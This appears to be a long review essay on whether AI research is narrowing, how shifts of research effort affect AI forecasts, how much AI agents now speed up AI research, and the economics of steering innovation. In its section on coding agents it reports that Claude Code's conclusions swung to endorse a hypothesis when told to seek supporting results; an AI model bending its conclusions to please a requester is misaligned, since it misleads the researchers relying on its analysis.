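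### Are companies narrower than universities?

Klinger and colleagues drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, some with at least one author from a company and some with none. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. They concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems, advertising and hardware for deep learning. The papers without company authors focused more on medicine, law and ethics, and on older techniques such as swarm optimisation, in which many candidate solutions move through a space of possibilities, each guided by the best results the others have found.

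The difference is much less clear between individual organisations. The researchers compared 188 companies, universities and other institutions between 2018 and 2020, allowing for how much each had published. They ran the comparison in 18 versions. The gap between companies and the rest was statistically significant in only five, with companies narrower in all five. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the narrowest institutions, alongside Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for individual institutions are very uncertain.

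Research at elite universities may be narrow because they work with companies. Sixty per cent of company papers also listed a university affiliation, and the most frequent partners were those same American universities. But companies may instead seek out departments that already share their interests. Klinger and colleagues call their study descriptive, and it can't distinguish between these explanations.

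Companies might also narrow the field by influencing other researchers. Company papers received 26.5 citations on average, against 13.6 for other papers, and still had roughly twice as many after adjusting for topic, year and number of institutions. Gnewuch and Ruas found a similar gap when they classified papers by funding instead of authorship. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with none.

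Some other claims about company influence are weaker. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding. They got these figures by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each, and it grows more slowly than the number of papers. The group with other funding was about five times as large, so it would score worse even if its papers were just as good.

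They also describe company-funded research as insular because it cites other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than average, but the other two groups favoured their own kind of paper even more. The references in company-funded papers were only slightly newer, with an average age of 4.8 years compared with 5.0 for unfunded papers.

Researchers also cite papers for reasons other than intellectual influence. They cite Meta's paper on PyTorch, for example, because they used the software. Giziński and colleagues tried to measure the spread of ideas more directly by tracking phrases that passed from one abstract to the papers citing it. The phrases that spread best came about equally from large technology companies, universities and collaborations between them. The team concludes that talk of company domination is oversimplified. That seems right for published ideas up to the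 early 2020s, but companies can also shape research by deciding who gets chips and salaries, which neither citations nor phrases measure.

### Concentration after the Transformer

Lu and colleagues, using more recent data, reach a bleaker conclusion. They argue that new methods come from recombining existing ideas, and that each breakthrough attracts so many researchers that the field loses the variety of ideas it needs for the next one.

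Their main evidence is a rise in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has nearly everything. Lu and colleagues applied it to keywords. For each year, a program picked the ten most distinctive words in every abstract and counted how many papers each word appeared in. If n keywords have counts x₁ to xₙ, from smallest to largest, the coefficient is:

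G = 2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) ÷ (n × total) − (n + 1) ÷ n

The coefficient stayed near 0.26 from 1990 until 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, and then rose to 0.33 within eight years. For example, if four keywords appear in 10, 19, 30 and 41 papers, the coefficient is 0.26. It rises to 0.33 if the counts change to 6, 18, 30 and 46, so that the most common keyword gains about an eighth and the least common loses two fifths. Citation inequality also rose, from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, and then fell slightly.

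To track individual ideas, the researchers treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun qualifies in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten the next. It is new the first time it qualifies, and dead after three years without qualifying. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, then declined both times. The total number of living ideas rose after each breakthrough, levelled off, and then dropped below the curve the researchers had fitted to its growth. The drop was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. They think a third decline may already have begun in the era of large language models, but say the years since 2022 are too few to be sure.

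They found a similar cycle in structural biology. New ideas there peaked with the spread of cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules, and again, at a lower level, after AlphaFold. Cryo-electron microscopy came out of university laboratories, so the cycle does not seem to depend on companies.

### Does each breakthrough use up the next one's ingredients?

The rise in concentration is probably real. A similar break appears whether the program picks five, ten or fifteen keywords per paper, and it fits the stagnation that Klinger and colleagues found from 2017 with a different method. Growth in the number of papers could also have raised the coefficient, since a larger collection contains more rare words, and Lu and colleagues report no test with equal numbers of papers from each year. However, computer science grew for decades before 2017 without any such rise.

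Keywords can become more concentrated even if ideas don't, though. A paper that uses a language model to schedule trains and one that uses it to translate medieval Latin would share their most prominent keywords but little else. Since late 2022, many researchers have also used language models to write their abstracts, which could make the wording more uniform even if the research is not.

Nouns have the opposite problem. "Attention" and "transformer" were ordinary words in computer science and engineering long before 2017, so the most important ideas of that year would not count as new, whereas a product name would. The researchers repeated the analysis with phrases instead of nouns and got the same cycles. This supports the finding, but a count of new terms still doesn't reflect that one idea may matter more than a thousand others.

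The claim that each cycle ends in a steeper decline has much weaker support. The researchers fitted a separate curve to each period, with six adjustable numbers per curve. The AlexNet period, from 2012 to 2017, has only six yearly values, and a curve that flexible can fit almost any six points. The end of the series is also uncertain because the data stop in December 2025. A noun needs ten papers in the following year to qualify, so papers that the database had not yet indexed could make ideas still in use look abandoned.

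Other parts of their evidence don't fit the argument well. If breakthroughs capture attention, AlexNet should have made keywords more concentrated, but the coefficient didn't change in 2012. After each breakthrough, AI also had more new ideas and fewer dying ones than the rest of computer science, while the rate of new ideas in other fields fell below its pre-2012 level. That looks more like AI drawing people and interest away from systems and theory than like AI running out of ideas. In structural biology, AlphaFold revived many ideas that had nearly gone out of use, because researchers could now work on proteins whose structures they had been unable to determine.

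Publications also omit whatever companies keep secret. A laboratory with thousands of staff could secretly be testing dozens of alternatives to the Transformer, or it could equally have put everyone on the same product. Published company papers are narrower than average, which slightly favours the second possibility, but companies have good reasons to hide their most unusual work.

Between 2017 and 2026, while the measure was getting worse, AI systems learned to predict protein structures, write software and prove conjectures that had been open for decades. The Transformer arrived five years after AlexNet, and large language models, which Lu and colleagues count as the third breakthrough, arrived about five years after that. If the field were running out of ingredients, these gaps should have started to lengthen.

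They could answer that large language models are Transformers, so the real test is whether anyone finds a replacement for the Transformer. Most of the achievements since 2017 come from developing one family of methods, and a field can do that very well while neglecting everything else. This answer is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test until we see whether another breakthrough comes. For now, there is good evidence that attention has concentrated but little to show that this has delayed anything.

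Lu and colleagues also present evidence from peer review that may suggest the field has not narrowed. If everyone were working on the same few ideas, papers ought to be easier to judge, but across 73,089 reviews from 2017 to 2025, reviewers' confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 5. Lu and colleagues attribute the fall to an influx of inexperienced reviewers and of papers outside reviewers' expertise. A change in the mix of conferences may also have contributed, since almost all the reviews from before 2021 came from a single conference.

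They also worry about a new rule at several conferences that requires people who submit more papers to review more. In their simulation of 100 scientists, five prolific ones did much of the reviewing, and the accepted papers clustered around those five people's tastes. The simulated reviewers penalised a paper 7.5 times as heavily for straying from their own taste as for straying from its author's expertise, so this outcome follows largely from the assumptions. The researchers offer the model as an illustration, not a prediction.

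### The case for concentrating on a winner

The field may have narrowed because one method clearly worked better than its rivals. If so, moving researchers to it produced more results, and some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that academics may stick with older methods out of habit, or because they lack the skills and computers for newer ones.

A shared method also makes researchers more useful to one another, because an improvement made in one area can be used in others. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) mostly criticizes AI's reliance on the Transformer but counts this as a benefit. Vision researchers once needed special training to follow papers on language, and now they can read them easily and borrow their techniques. Robotics benefited in the same way when Google turned a model trained on web text and images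 into a robot controller.

The main counterargument is that a method's lead partly reflects the effort already put into it. Fishman and Hancox-Li point to the software libraries, practical skills and published results that have built up around neural networks. Anyone who tries something else starts without them, so a fair comparison would require similar work on the alternative. In their example from computer vision, Transformers had overtaken convolutional networks, but convolutional networks became competitive again on large image collections after researchers added some of the engineering improvements from Transformers. Similar neglect may have held back the LSTM networks in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

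Individual researchers have little reason to correct this narrowing. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers choose between the dominant technology and a weaker alternative. In the model, they have strong incentives to choose the dominant one, even when society would benefit from continued work on the alternative. Someone who spends ten years on an unfashionable method bears the loss alone if it fails, but shares the benefits with everyone else if it works.

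Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient, but they argue that a field can push its current method hard and still keep enough variety to find the next one. They say that nobody can identify the next breakthrough in advance, and that neither citation patterns nor peer reviews reliably pick it out, so it makes sense to protect a range of ideas.

The economists' research equation suggests that moving some researchers to alternative methods could slow the leading method only slightly. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on the leading method and 10 on alternatives. If 100 people switch, and λ is 0.5 because researchers often duplicate each other's work, the leading method advances about 5 per cent more slowly. The alternatives now have 110 people and advance more than three times as fast. This assumes that the people who switch are just as productive in their new work and have the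 computers they need. It also leaves out whether the alternatives lead anywhere, and most probably don't. Still, it is probably best to have some researchers working on alternatives, and none of the studies can show whether AI research is already too concentrated.

### Do AI tools narrow the search for ideas?

As AI systems take over more research, the variety of that research will depend partly on which topics they work on. The largest study so far, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* by Hao, Xu and colleagues, looks at AI as a tool in other sciences. It examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.4 years sooner.

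As a group, though, the papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics. The researchers used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a point in space, so that papers on similar subjects lay close together. They took samples of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest member. This distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for papers that used AI. Papers citing the same AI-based work were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which the researchers interpret as many people working on the same popular problems without much exchange.

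The narrowing is a modest difference between two groups of papers, not a change in science over time. Only 0.75 per cent of the papers used AI, so the other 99 per cent could have stayed as varied as ever. The most likely cause is that scientists use AI where data is plentiful. Hao and colleagues excluded computer science and mathematics, and they say they can't fully establish causation. The sociologist James Evans co-wrote both this study and Lu and colleagues' paper, so the two are not entirely independent.

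Newer evidence is mixed on whether AI agents that propose their own research would narrow the field. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared agents' proposals with papers that people wrote in 2026. The agents matched the human researchers' problems and motivations far more often than their approaches. They seem to absorb a field's sense of what is worth studying, which could reinforce existing fashions, but they don't just copy its methods. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) reports that 78.4 per cent of the agents' ideas recombined elements of the papers they had been given. Human researchers also largely recombine existing ideas, so this is not in itself a sign of narrowness. The agents' preference for common models and standard metrics in experiments is more worrying, because researchers who rely on the agents would keep testing ideas in the same few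 ways.

Agents' work can be quite varied when someone else has chosen the question. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent worked on it 20 times. OpenAI's Codex averaged 18 statistical analyses per attempt, close to the human average of 16, and Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 53. Codex matched the human teams' diversity of methods, and both agents' estimates were mostly similar to the human ones. The agents' conclusions were easier to manipulate than their estimates. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of attempts that endorsed it rose from 10 to 90 per cent, although the estimates hardly changed.

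AI agents may spread their attention less widely when they can see what other agents are doing. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, showed 1,000 agents the abstracts of 114 economics papers and asked which they would read in full. Half of the agents chose independently and together picked 90 different papers. The other half could see how many earlier agents in their group had chosen each paper, and picked only 73. Their choices were also more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.84 compared with 0.75 for the independent group. In a second experiment, Chupilkin gave randomly chosen papers five fictitious early votes, and the rate at which later agents selected them rose from 14 to 60 per cent.

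Even 500 independent agents ignored 24 of the 114 papers, so popularity was not the only cause of narrowness. The agents were all copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and shared its preferences. A mixture of models might have covered more papers. Choosing what to read is a much smaller decision than choosing what to study, so the experiment is only suggestive evidence about how researchers choose topics.

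*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to work out when AI advice would reduce variety. It represents a research strategy as a list of yes-or-no decisions, such as which animal to test a drug on. If each decision can be judged separately, a team can improve its strategy one decision at a time. If the value of a decision depends on many others, a change that helps one team can harm another. The simulated teams can experiment, copy a successful neighbour or ask an AI system for advice on some of the decisions.

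When the AI system gave every team the same advice, it helped only if the decisions it covered were fairly independent of the rest and teams consulted it in moderation. Otherwise the teams converged too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run. Picking at random from several good recommendations helped only on the same kinds of problem. Advice tailored to each team's other decisions helped on a much wider range of problems and could increase variety. To give such advice in a real laboratory, the system would need information about those decisions, many of which depend on unwritten local skills and habits.

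## How should a forecaster allow for shifts in attention?

The simplest way to forecast AI is to plot past scores against time and extend the line. This often works quite well, but it assumes that total effort will keep growing. AI companies have been adding staff and compute very quickly, so the past trend shows only what happened while both were growing fast. Extending the line also assumes that researchers will keep working on the same things.

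Total research effort and its division among fields can change independently. If investors lose interest in AI, effort grows more slowly and most trends flatten together. If laboratories move people and chips from software to chemistry, total effort stays the same, but progress slows in software and speeds up in chemistry. Forecasters can't foresee either change from a chart of past scores.

### The forecasts for MATH

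In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of school competition problems that his group had recently released. The best system at the time solved 6.9 per cent of them. Professional forecasters, competing for prize money, predicted that the best score would reach 12.7 per cent by the end of June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that it reached 50.3 per cent. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50 per cent until 2025.

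A shift of effort explains most of this miss. The 50.3 per cent came from Minerva, Google's model with extra training on mathematics. The general model it was built on scored 8.8 per cent, so the forecast of 12.7 per cent was slightly too high for a general model. The forecasters did not foresee that, within a year, a company with one of the largest language models would train it further on mathematics.

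The forecasters were also unlucky with the date. Google published its result on the day the forecasts were due to be scored. If they had been scored a day earlier, when the published record was still about 7 per cent, they would have looked a little too optimistic.

Attention doesn't explain every forecasting error, though. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, the forecast was 57 per cent and the result was 68 per cent. Special training on mathematics can explain little of that gap, so general progress was also faster than expected. Progress was slower than forecast on a test of recognising images altered to fool the system. Perhaps few people were working on that problem, but Steinhardt did not measure this.

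The effect of Google's special effort was also short-lived, since GPT-4 reached a similar level within a year. By mid-2023 the record was 69.6 per cent, which Steinhardt (2023) credits to a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics. Shifts of attention therefore matter most for forecasts of a particular task a year or two ahead. Over longer periods, general models tend to catch up on tasks like this one, so the forecast depends more on general progress.

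Raising every forecast because of MATH would be a mistake. A 2023 review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy cites an earlier analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. More recent errors have been underestimates. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores predictions made that January, and the one about software tasks looked too cautious by early March.

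### Building a forecast

A forecaster can start by separating general progress from progress on the task being forecast. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, for example, compares an index of general capability with separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Anthropic's Claude models have consistently done better on software than their general level would suggest, and worse on mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since two 2026 models came within a point of their general level.

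Suppose the trend in general capability implies a score of 60 per cent on a chemistry benchmark next year, but one company's models usually score 8 points lower in chemistry than their general capability implies. If nothing changes, the forecast for that company is 52 per cent. If the company has just hired forty chemists, the gap may close and the forecast should move towards 60 per cent. The gap is only a rough measure of attention, because a shortage of chemistry data could also cause it.

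The next step is to look for signs that effort is moving. Training environments are among the most useful signs. These are automatically graded, simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. The delays below are rough judgements based on the history of AI, not measurements.

| Sign | What may follow | Rough delay before results |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments or automatic checkers for the task | Laboratories train models on it directly | Months to a year |
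| A new benchmark that leading models fail | Laboratories compete for the record | One to two years |
| Recruitment of experienced specialists | A dedicated team | One to three years |
| A large funding round | Hiring and data collection | A year for demonstrations, longer for reliable systems |
| New grants for doctoral students | More trained researchers | About five years |

Each sign can mislead. Most new benchmarks attract little work, so a benchmark is a stronger sign once several leading laboratories report scores on it. Funding rounds often follow good results, as they did in robotics, so a forecaster who has already included those results in the trend would count them twice by also adjusting for the funding.

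Shifts in funding are themselves hard to predict. *Predictions*, in which the annual *State of AI Report* grades its own forecasts, finds that most of the misses were about timing. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. This did happen, but it took longer. The forecasts also tended to underestimate investors' enthusiasm, and the worst recent miss concerned investment in humanoid robots. It is therefore better to give a delay as a range than as a single date.

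Finally, the forecast needs a wider range if few people have tried the task. A low score after two or three attempts is much weaker evidence that a task is difficult than a low score after years of sustained work. One reader of Steinhardt's 2022 post made this point about MATH and gave LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, as another example. The best score on LAMBADA rose from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of the paper that introduced it. Pessimism can also discourage people from working on a task. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that MATH was a pointless dataset because models were so far from solving it.

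A forecaster can widen the range by combining two forecasts. For MATH in 2021, a forecaster might have given a 70 per cent chance that no leading laboratory would make a special effort within the year, with a score anywhere from 7 to 18 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance that one would, with a score anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. The combined forecast has a median of about 15 per cent, close to what the real forecasters said, but it includes a 7.5 per cent chance of a score above 50 per cent. The actual result would still have been surprising, but not absurd. These numbers benefit from hindsight, and the hard part in 2021 would have been choosing the 30 per cent.

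Neglect alone does not justify a high upper limit. On MATH, models had plenty of mathematical text to learn from, and answers were easy to check. A popular public contest brought extra attention to RNA structures, but there was little data and almost no immediate progress.

### What if compute grows more slowly?

A forecaster can apply the same approach to total effort, and the best-developed example concerns time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI systems on the same tasks to find the task length at which each system succeeded half the time. The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

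The horizon has since grown faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours. The researchers used new, harder tasks with checkable answers, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with the early ones.

Part of this faster growth may have come from a shift in effort. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) used a sizeable share of compute. A company can raise that share quickly when it is low, but can't keep raising it indefinitely. The prediction was reasonable, but there was no sign of the slowdown by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months still means tenfold growth a year.

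Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what would happen if compute stopped growing so fast. They assume that the time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute C. They also assume that A follows the economists' research equation, with the compute used for experiments, E, as the only research input. In a steady state, A then grows λ/β times as fast as E, where λ/β is the returns to research. This gives:

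growth of Y = s × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

Here s is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, which means that ten times as much training compute, with the same algorithms, makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. If C and E both grow at the rate g, the equation becomes:

growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × g

Everything on the right side of the equation except g is constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Growth is measured on a log scale here, so halving it means compute doubles every year instead of quadrupling.

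The result depends on s staying constant as models get larger. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in a family share nearly the same algorithms. On a logarithmic chart, a single slope fitted the 30 data points well, although the largest models gained somewhat less than it predicted. The researchers don't consider this decisive, because they had only two families and estimated some horizons from other benchmarks. If the gains do shrink with size, a slowdown in compute would cause longer delays than the simple model predicts.

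For example, for the horizon to grow from 27 hours to 1,000 hours (about six months of full-time work), it must increase 37-fold, which takes 5.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 19 months, until mid-2028. If compute growth halves, each doubling would take 7.2 months and the total would rise to about 38 months, until early 2030.

The second date assumes that compute drives all of the current growth, which is doubtful. In OpenAI's data up to 2025, time horizons and compute grew at nearly the same rate. Time horizons now grow tenfold a year. If the pattern still held, compute would also be growing about tenfold a year, far faster than its long-run trend, so something else has probably contributed. If half of the growth came from other sources that continued as before, halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of horizons by only a quarter, and horizons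 would take about 25 months to reach 1,000 hours.

Progress has already outpaced some published forecasts. Using OpenAI's spending projections, Whitfill and colleagues expected models to reach a one-month horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At the current rate, models would reach that horizon, about 167 working hours, around September 2027.

### What the model assumes about labour

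In the main version of the model, extra researchers make no difference because only experimental compute limits research. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple. The assumption also means that AI systems could not accelerate progress indefinitely by doing research on a fixed stock of chips.

An appendix adds human researchers, giving them about two thirds of the weight in research and experimental compute the other third, and assumes that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50, and reaching 1,000 hours takes about 34 months instead of 38. Adding researchers makes little difference because compute also improves models directly, through larger training runs, and because staff grows much more slowly than compute.

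The appendix is most useful for distinguishing a shortage of chips from a shortage of money. If a lack of electricity held back new data centres, companies could keep hiring, and the 45 per cent figure would apply. If investors withdrew, hiring would slow too. Whitfill and colleagues point out that the same investment drives both inputs, and that if both slow in proportion, the full 50 per cent figure applies.

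### Could there be another AI winter?

Senator describes three ways a boom can end. People may become disillusioned, as they did with expert systems. Expectations may deflate slowly as people learn what the technology is good for, which Senator considers the best outcome. Or the technology may meet or exceed the hopes for it, as the internet eventually did. Bengio and colleagues also think progress could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030, though they mention shortages of data and energy, not money, as causes of a slowdown.

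The compute model gives a rough estimate of how much disillusionment would slow progress now. Suppose compute has been growing fourfold a year, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year. If spending stopped growing, compute would still grow 1.4-fold a year, about a quarter of its previous growth rate in logarithmic terms. Each doubling of the time horizon would take about 15 months, and reaching a horizon of 1,000 hours would take about six and a half years. If spending also halved at the start, cheaper compute would take about two years to make up the loss.

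A forecaster who gave this scenario a 20 per cent chance and the current trend 80 per cent would still find it most likely that AI reaches 1,000 hours in about 19 months, but the average wait would rise to about 31 months. The possibility of a winter therefore changes the late end of a forecast much more than its centre.

A collapse in AI funding would limit researchers' compute more today than it did in the 1980s. Manufacturers then made specialised AI workstations in small numbers and sold them mainly to research laboratories, according to Senator. When that market collapsed, ordinary workstations kept getting faster and cheaper because other customers were buying them, and speech researchers benefited whether or not investors liked AI. Today's largest training runs need data centres that companies build mainly for AI, so a collapse in AI funding would directly slow the growth of compute.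 It would probably also slow most capabilities at the same time, since so many depend on the same general models.

Other differences would reduce the damage. Chips would still work after their owners went bankrupt, and someone would probably buy or rent them cheaply. Universities and small companies might then afford experiments that they can't now, which could spread research over more approaches even while the largest models stopped growing. Today's chip suppliers are also among the richest companies in the world and are better able to survive a few bad years than specialist workstation makers such as Symbolics were.

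Another difference is that AI agents now do some of the research. When funding fell in the late 1980s, researchers found other jobs or renamed their projects, but agents can keep working on AI for any company that can pay for their chips and electricity.

### When AI systems do the research

AI research agents also complicate forecasts if the boom continues. Forecasters who extend a trend line normally assume that companies must keep hiring to sustain progress. But if AI systems can do much of the work, each improvement in AI adds research labour for the next one, and the trend could steepen without more staff.

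The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year.

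The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. At 1.1, there is hardly any acceleration to explain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 per cent.

If the twofold estimate is right, AI must have increased the supply of research labour much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), who is at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so algorithms had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which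 brings the estimate to around tenfold. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff suggest about twelvefold, but Cotra considers the calculation very uncertain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means research compute. Progress doubles if labour alone rises about 3.5-fold, or if labour and compute both double. Allowing for a likely increase in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

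The disagreement is largely about how much compute Anthropic's experiments used, which only the company knows. Tadepalli infers the increase in compute from incentives, which shows only that AI's share could be much lower than 80 per cent. The difference matters most to a forecaster if compute becomes scarce. A chip shortage would remove much of the acceleration if Tadepalli is right, but less of it if AI labour is the main cause.

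Earlier forecasts now look cautious. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 forecasters with strong track records how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median answer was 20 per cent, and the forecasters' was 8 per cent. A doubling at one company doesn't settle the question, and it was measured differently, but it makes 8 per cent look too low.

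The amount of AI labour could become enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a day. If AI systems became as good as expert researchers without costing more to run, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million expert researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

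When labour is this plentiful, whoever allocates compute also allocates research attention. Moving human researchers to a new field takes years if they have to retrain, and some refuse to go. A manager can move a thousand AI agents from mathematics to robotics in an afternoon by giving them new instructions and a share of the chips. The same chips also have to run experiments, train new models and serve customers, so giving one project more compute leaves less for the others.

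A forecaster should therefore shorten the delays only for work that AI agents can do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't check the choice of a research direction. Plentiful AI labour is therefore likely to speed up software and mathematics first. It could also give more influence to the few people who still choose research directions, because each of their decisions would direct far more labour.

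Hiring figures and doctoral programmes will become weaker signs of where research is heading, and how laboratories divide their compute will become a stronger one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates compute and how much of its research AI performs. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring leading companies to report such figures, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Until more companies publish them, an outside forecaster may learn that a laboratory has turned to a new problem only when it announces the result, as happened with the MATH benchmark in 2022.

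## Can funders, laboratories or governments steer AI by redirecting effort?

Funders, companies and governments can try to cause the shifts in attention that forecasters try to anticipate. Some want to change which capabilities arrive first, and others want to change the pace of progress.

A single measure often changes both the direction and the pace of AI research. Grants meant to move researchers into medical AI may also attract people from outside the field, which adds to total effort. A tax meant to slow large training runs makes small models more attractive, so some researchers change topic. An attempt to change direction fails if researchers just rename their old projects to suit the new grants, or if their results help every field equally. An attempt to slow the pace fails if enough developers can carry on elsewhere.

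### Why researchers crowd into established methods

Economists use the term "directed technical change" for the study of how researchers choose between technologies. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) set out a leading model in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. In the model, firms can produce goods with clean or dirty machines, and each scientist decides which kind to improve. A successful scientist improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage and earns a temporary monopoly on it.

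Scientists go where they expect more profit. An improvement earns more in a large market, and it is also worth more when it builds on an advanced machine. Prices push the other way, because the smaller sector's product is scarce and sells for more. The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which here measures how readily buyers replace one product with the other. If the two sectors are equally easy to improve, the model implies roughly:

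reward in the leading sector ÷ reward in the lagging sector = L^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

L is how many times more advanced the leading sector is than the lagging one, and α is the share of production costs spent on machines. When ε is below 1, the exponent is negative and the lagging sector pays better. When ε is above 1, the leading sector pays better, so it attracts more scientists and its lead grows.

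Suppose the leading technology is twice as advanced, α is a third and ε is 4. The exponent is then 2, so work on the leading technology earns four times the reward, and a subsidy has to quadruple the reward for work on the other one. As the lagging technology catches up, the necessary subsidy shrinks. At a lead of 1.5 it has to multiply the reward by only 2.25, and once the lagging technology has overtaken its rival, scientists keep working on it without a subsidy. Waiting until the lead has grown to 3 would mean multiplying the reward by nine.

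A temporary subsidy is enough in this model only if the two products are close substitutes. If they are weak substitutes, Acemoglu and colleagues find that the government must intervene permanently to prevent an environmental disaster. Statistical speech recognition and hand-written rules were close substitutes, since someone who wants a transcript doesn't care how the program works. IBM paid for the statistical method while it was unproven, and after it began winning contests it no longer needed a special sponsor. A method for checking the safety of an AI model doesn't replace the model, so a few years of grants probably won't make safety research self-sustaining unless customers demand it or laws require it.

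The evidence for the theory is mixed. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reviews the environmental research and finds ample evidence that inventors respond to fuel and energy prices. But *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (2021), which uses data on whole industries, found little sign that demand steers innovation, though it did find that industries tend to keep innovating where they have innovated before. The theory's claim about established methods therefore has better support than its claim about large markets.

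Acemoglu (2023) argues in *Distorted Innovation* that researchers choose topics for excitement and reputation as well as money. His example is AI, where the prestige of matching human performance may draw researchers towards automation and away from tools that help workers. He concedes that it is hard to tell objectively whether a research community's enthusiasm is a fad.

### What does it cost to move a scientist?

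The basic model unrealistically assumes that scientists can change sector freely. Nowzohour (2021) added a switching cost in *Can adjustment costs in research derail the transition to green growth?* The best-known measurement of such a cost comes from biomedicine, in economist Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science*.

Scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly propose their own topics, but the agency sometimes sets money aside for a topic and invites applications. Myers (2020) used these invitations to estimate how much extra money it takes to attract scientists to topics further from their usual work. The study covered 2002 to 2009 and measured this distance by comparing the wording of the invitation with the abstracts of the scientist's earlier papers, according to ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* The estimate accounts for competition, since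 each applicant is less likely to win when many apply.

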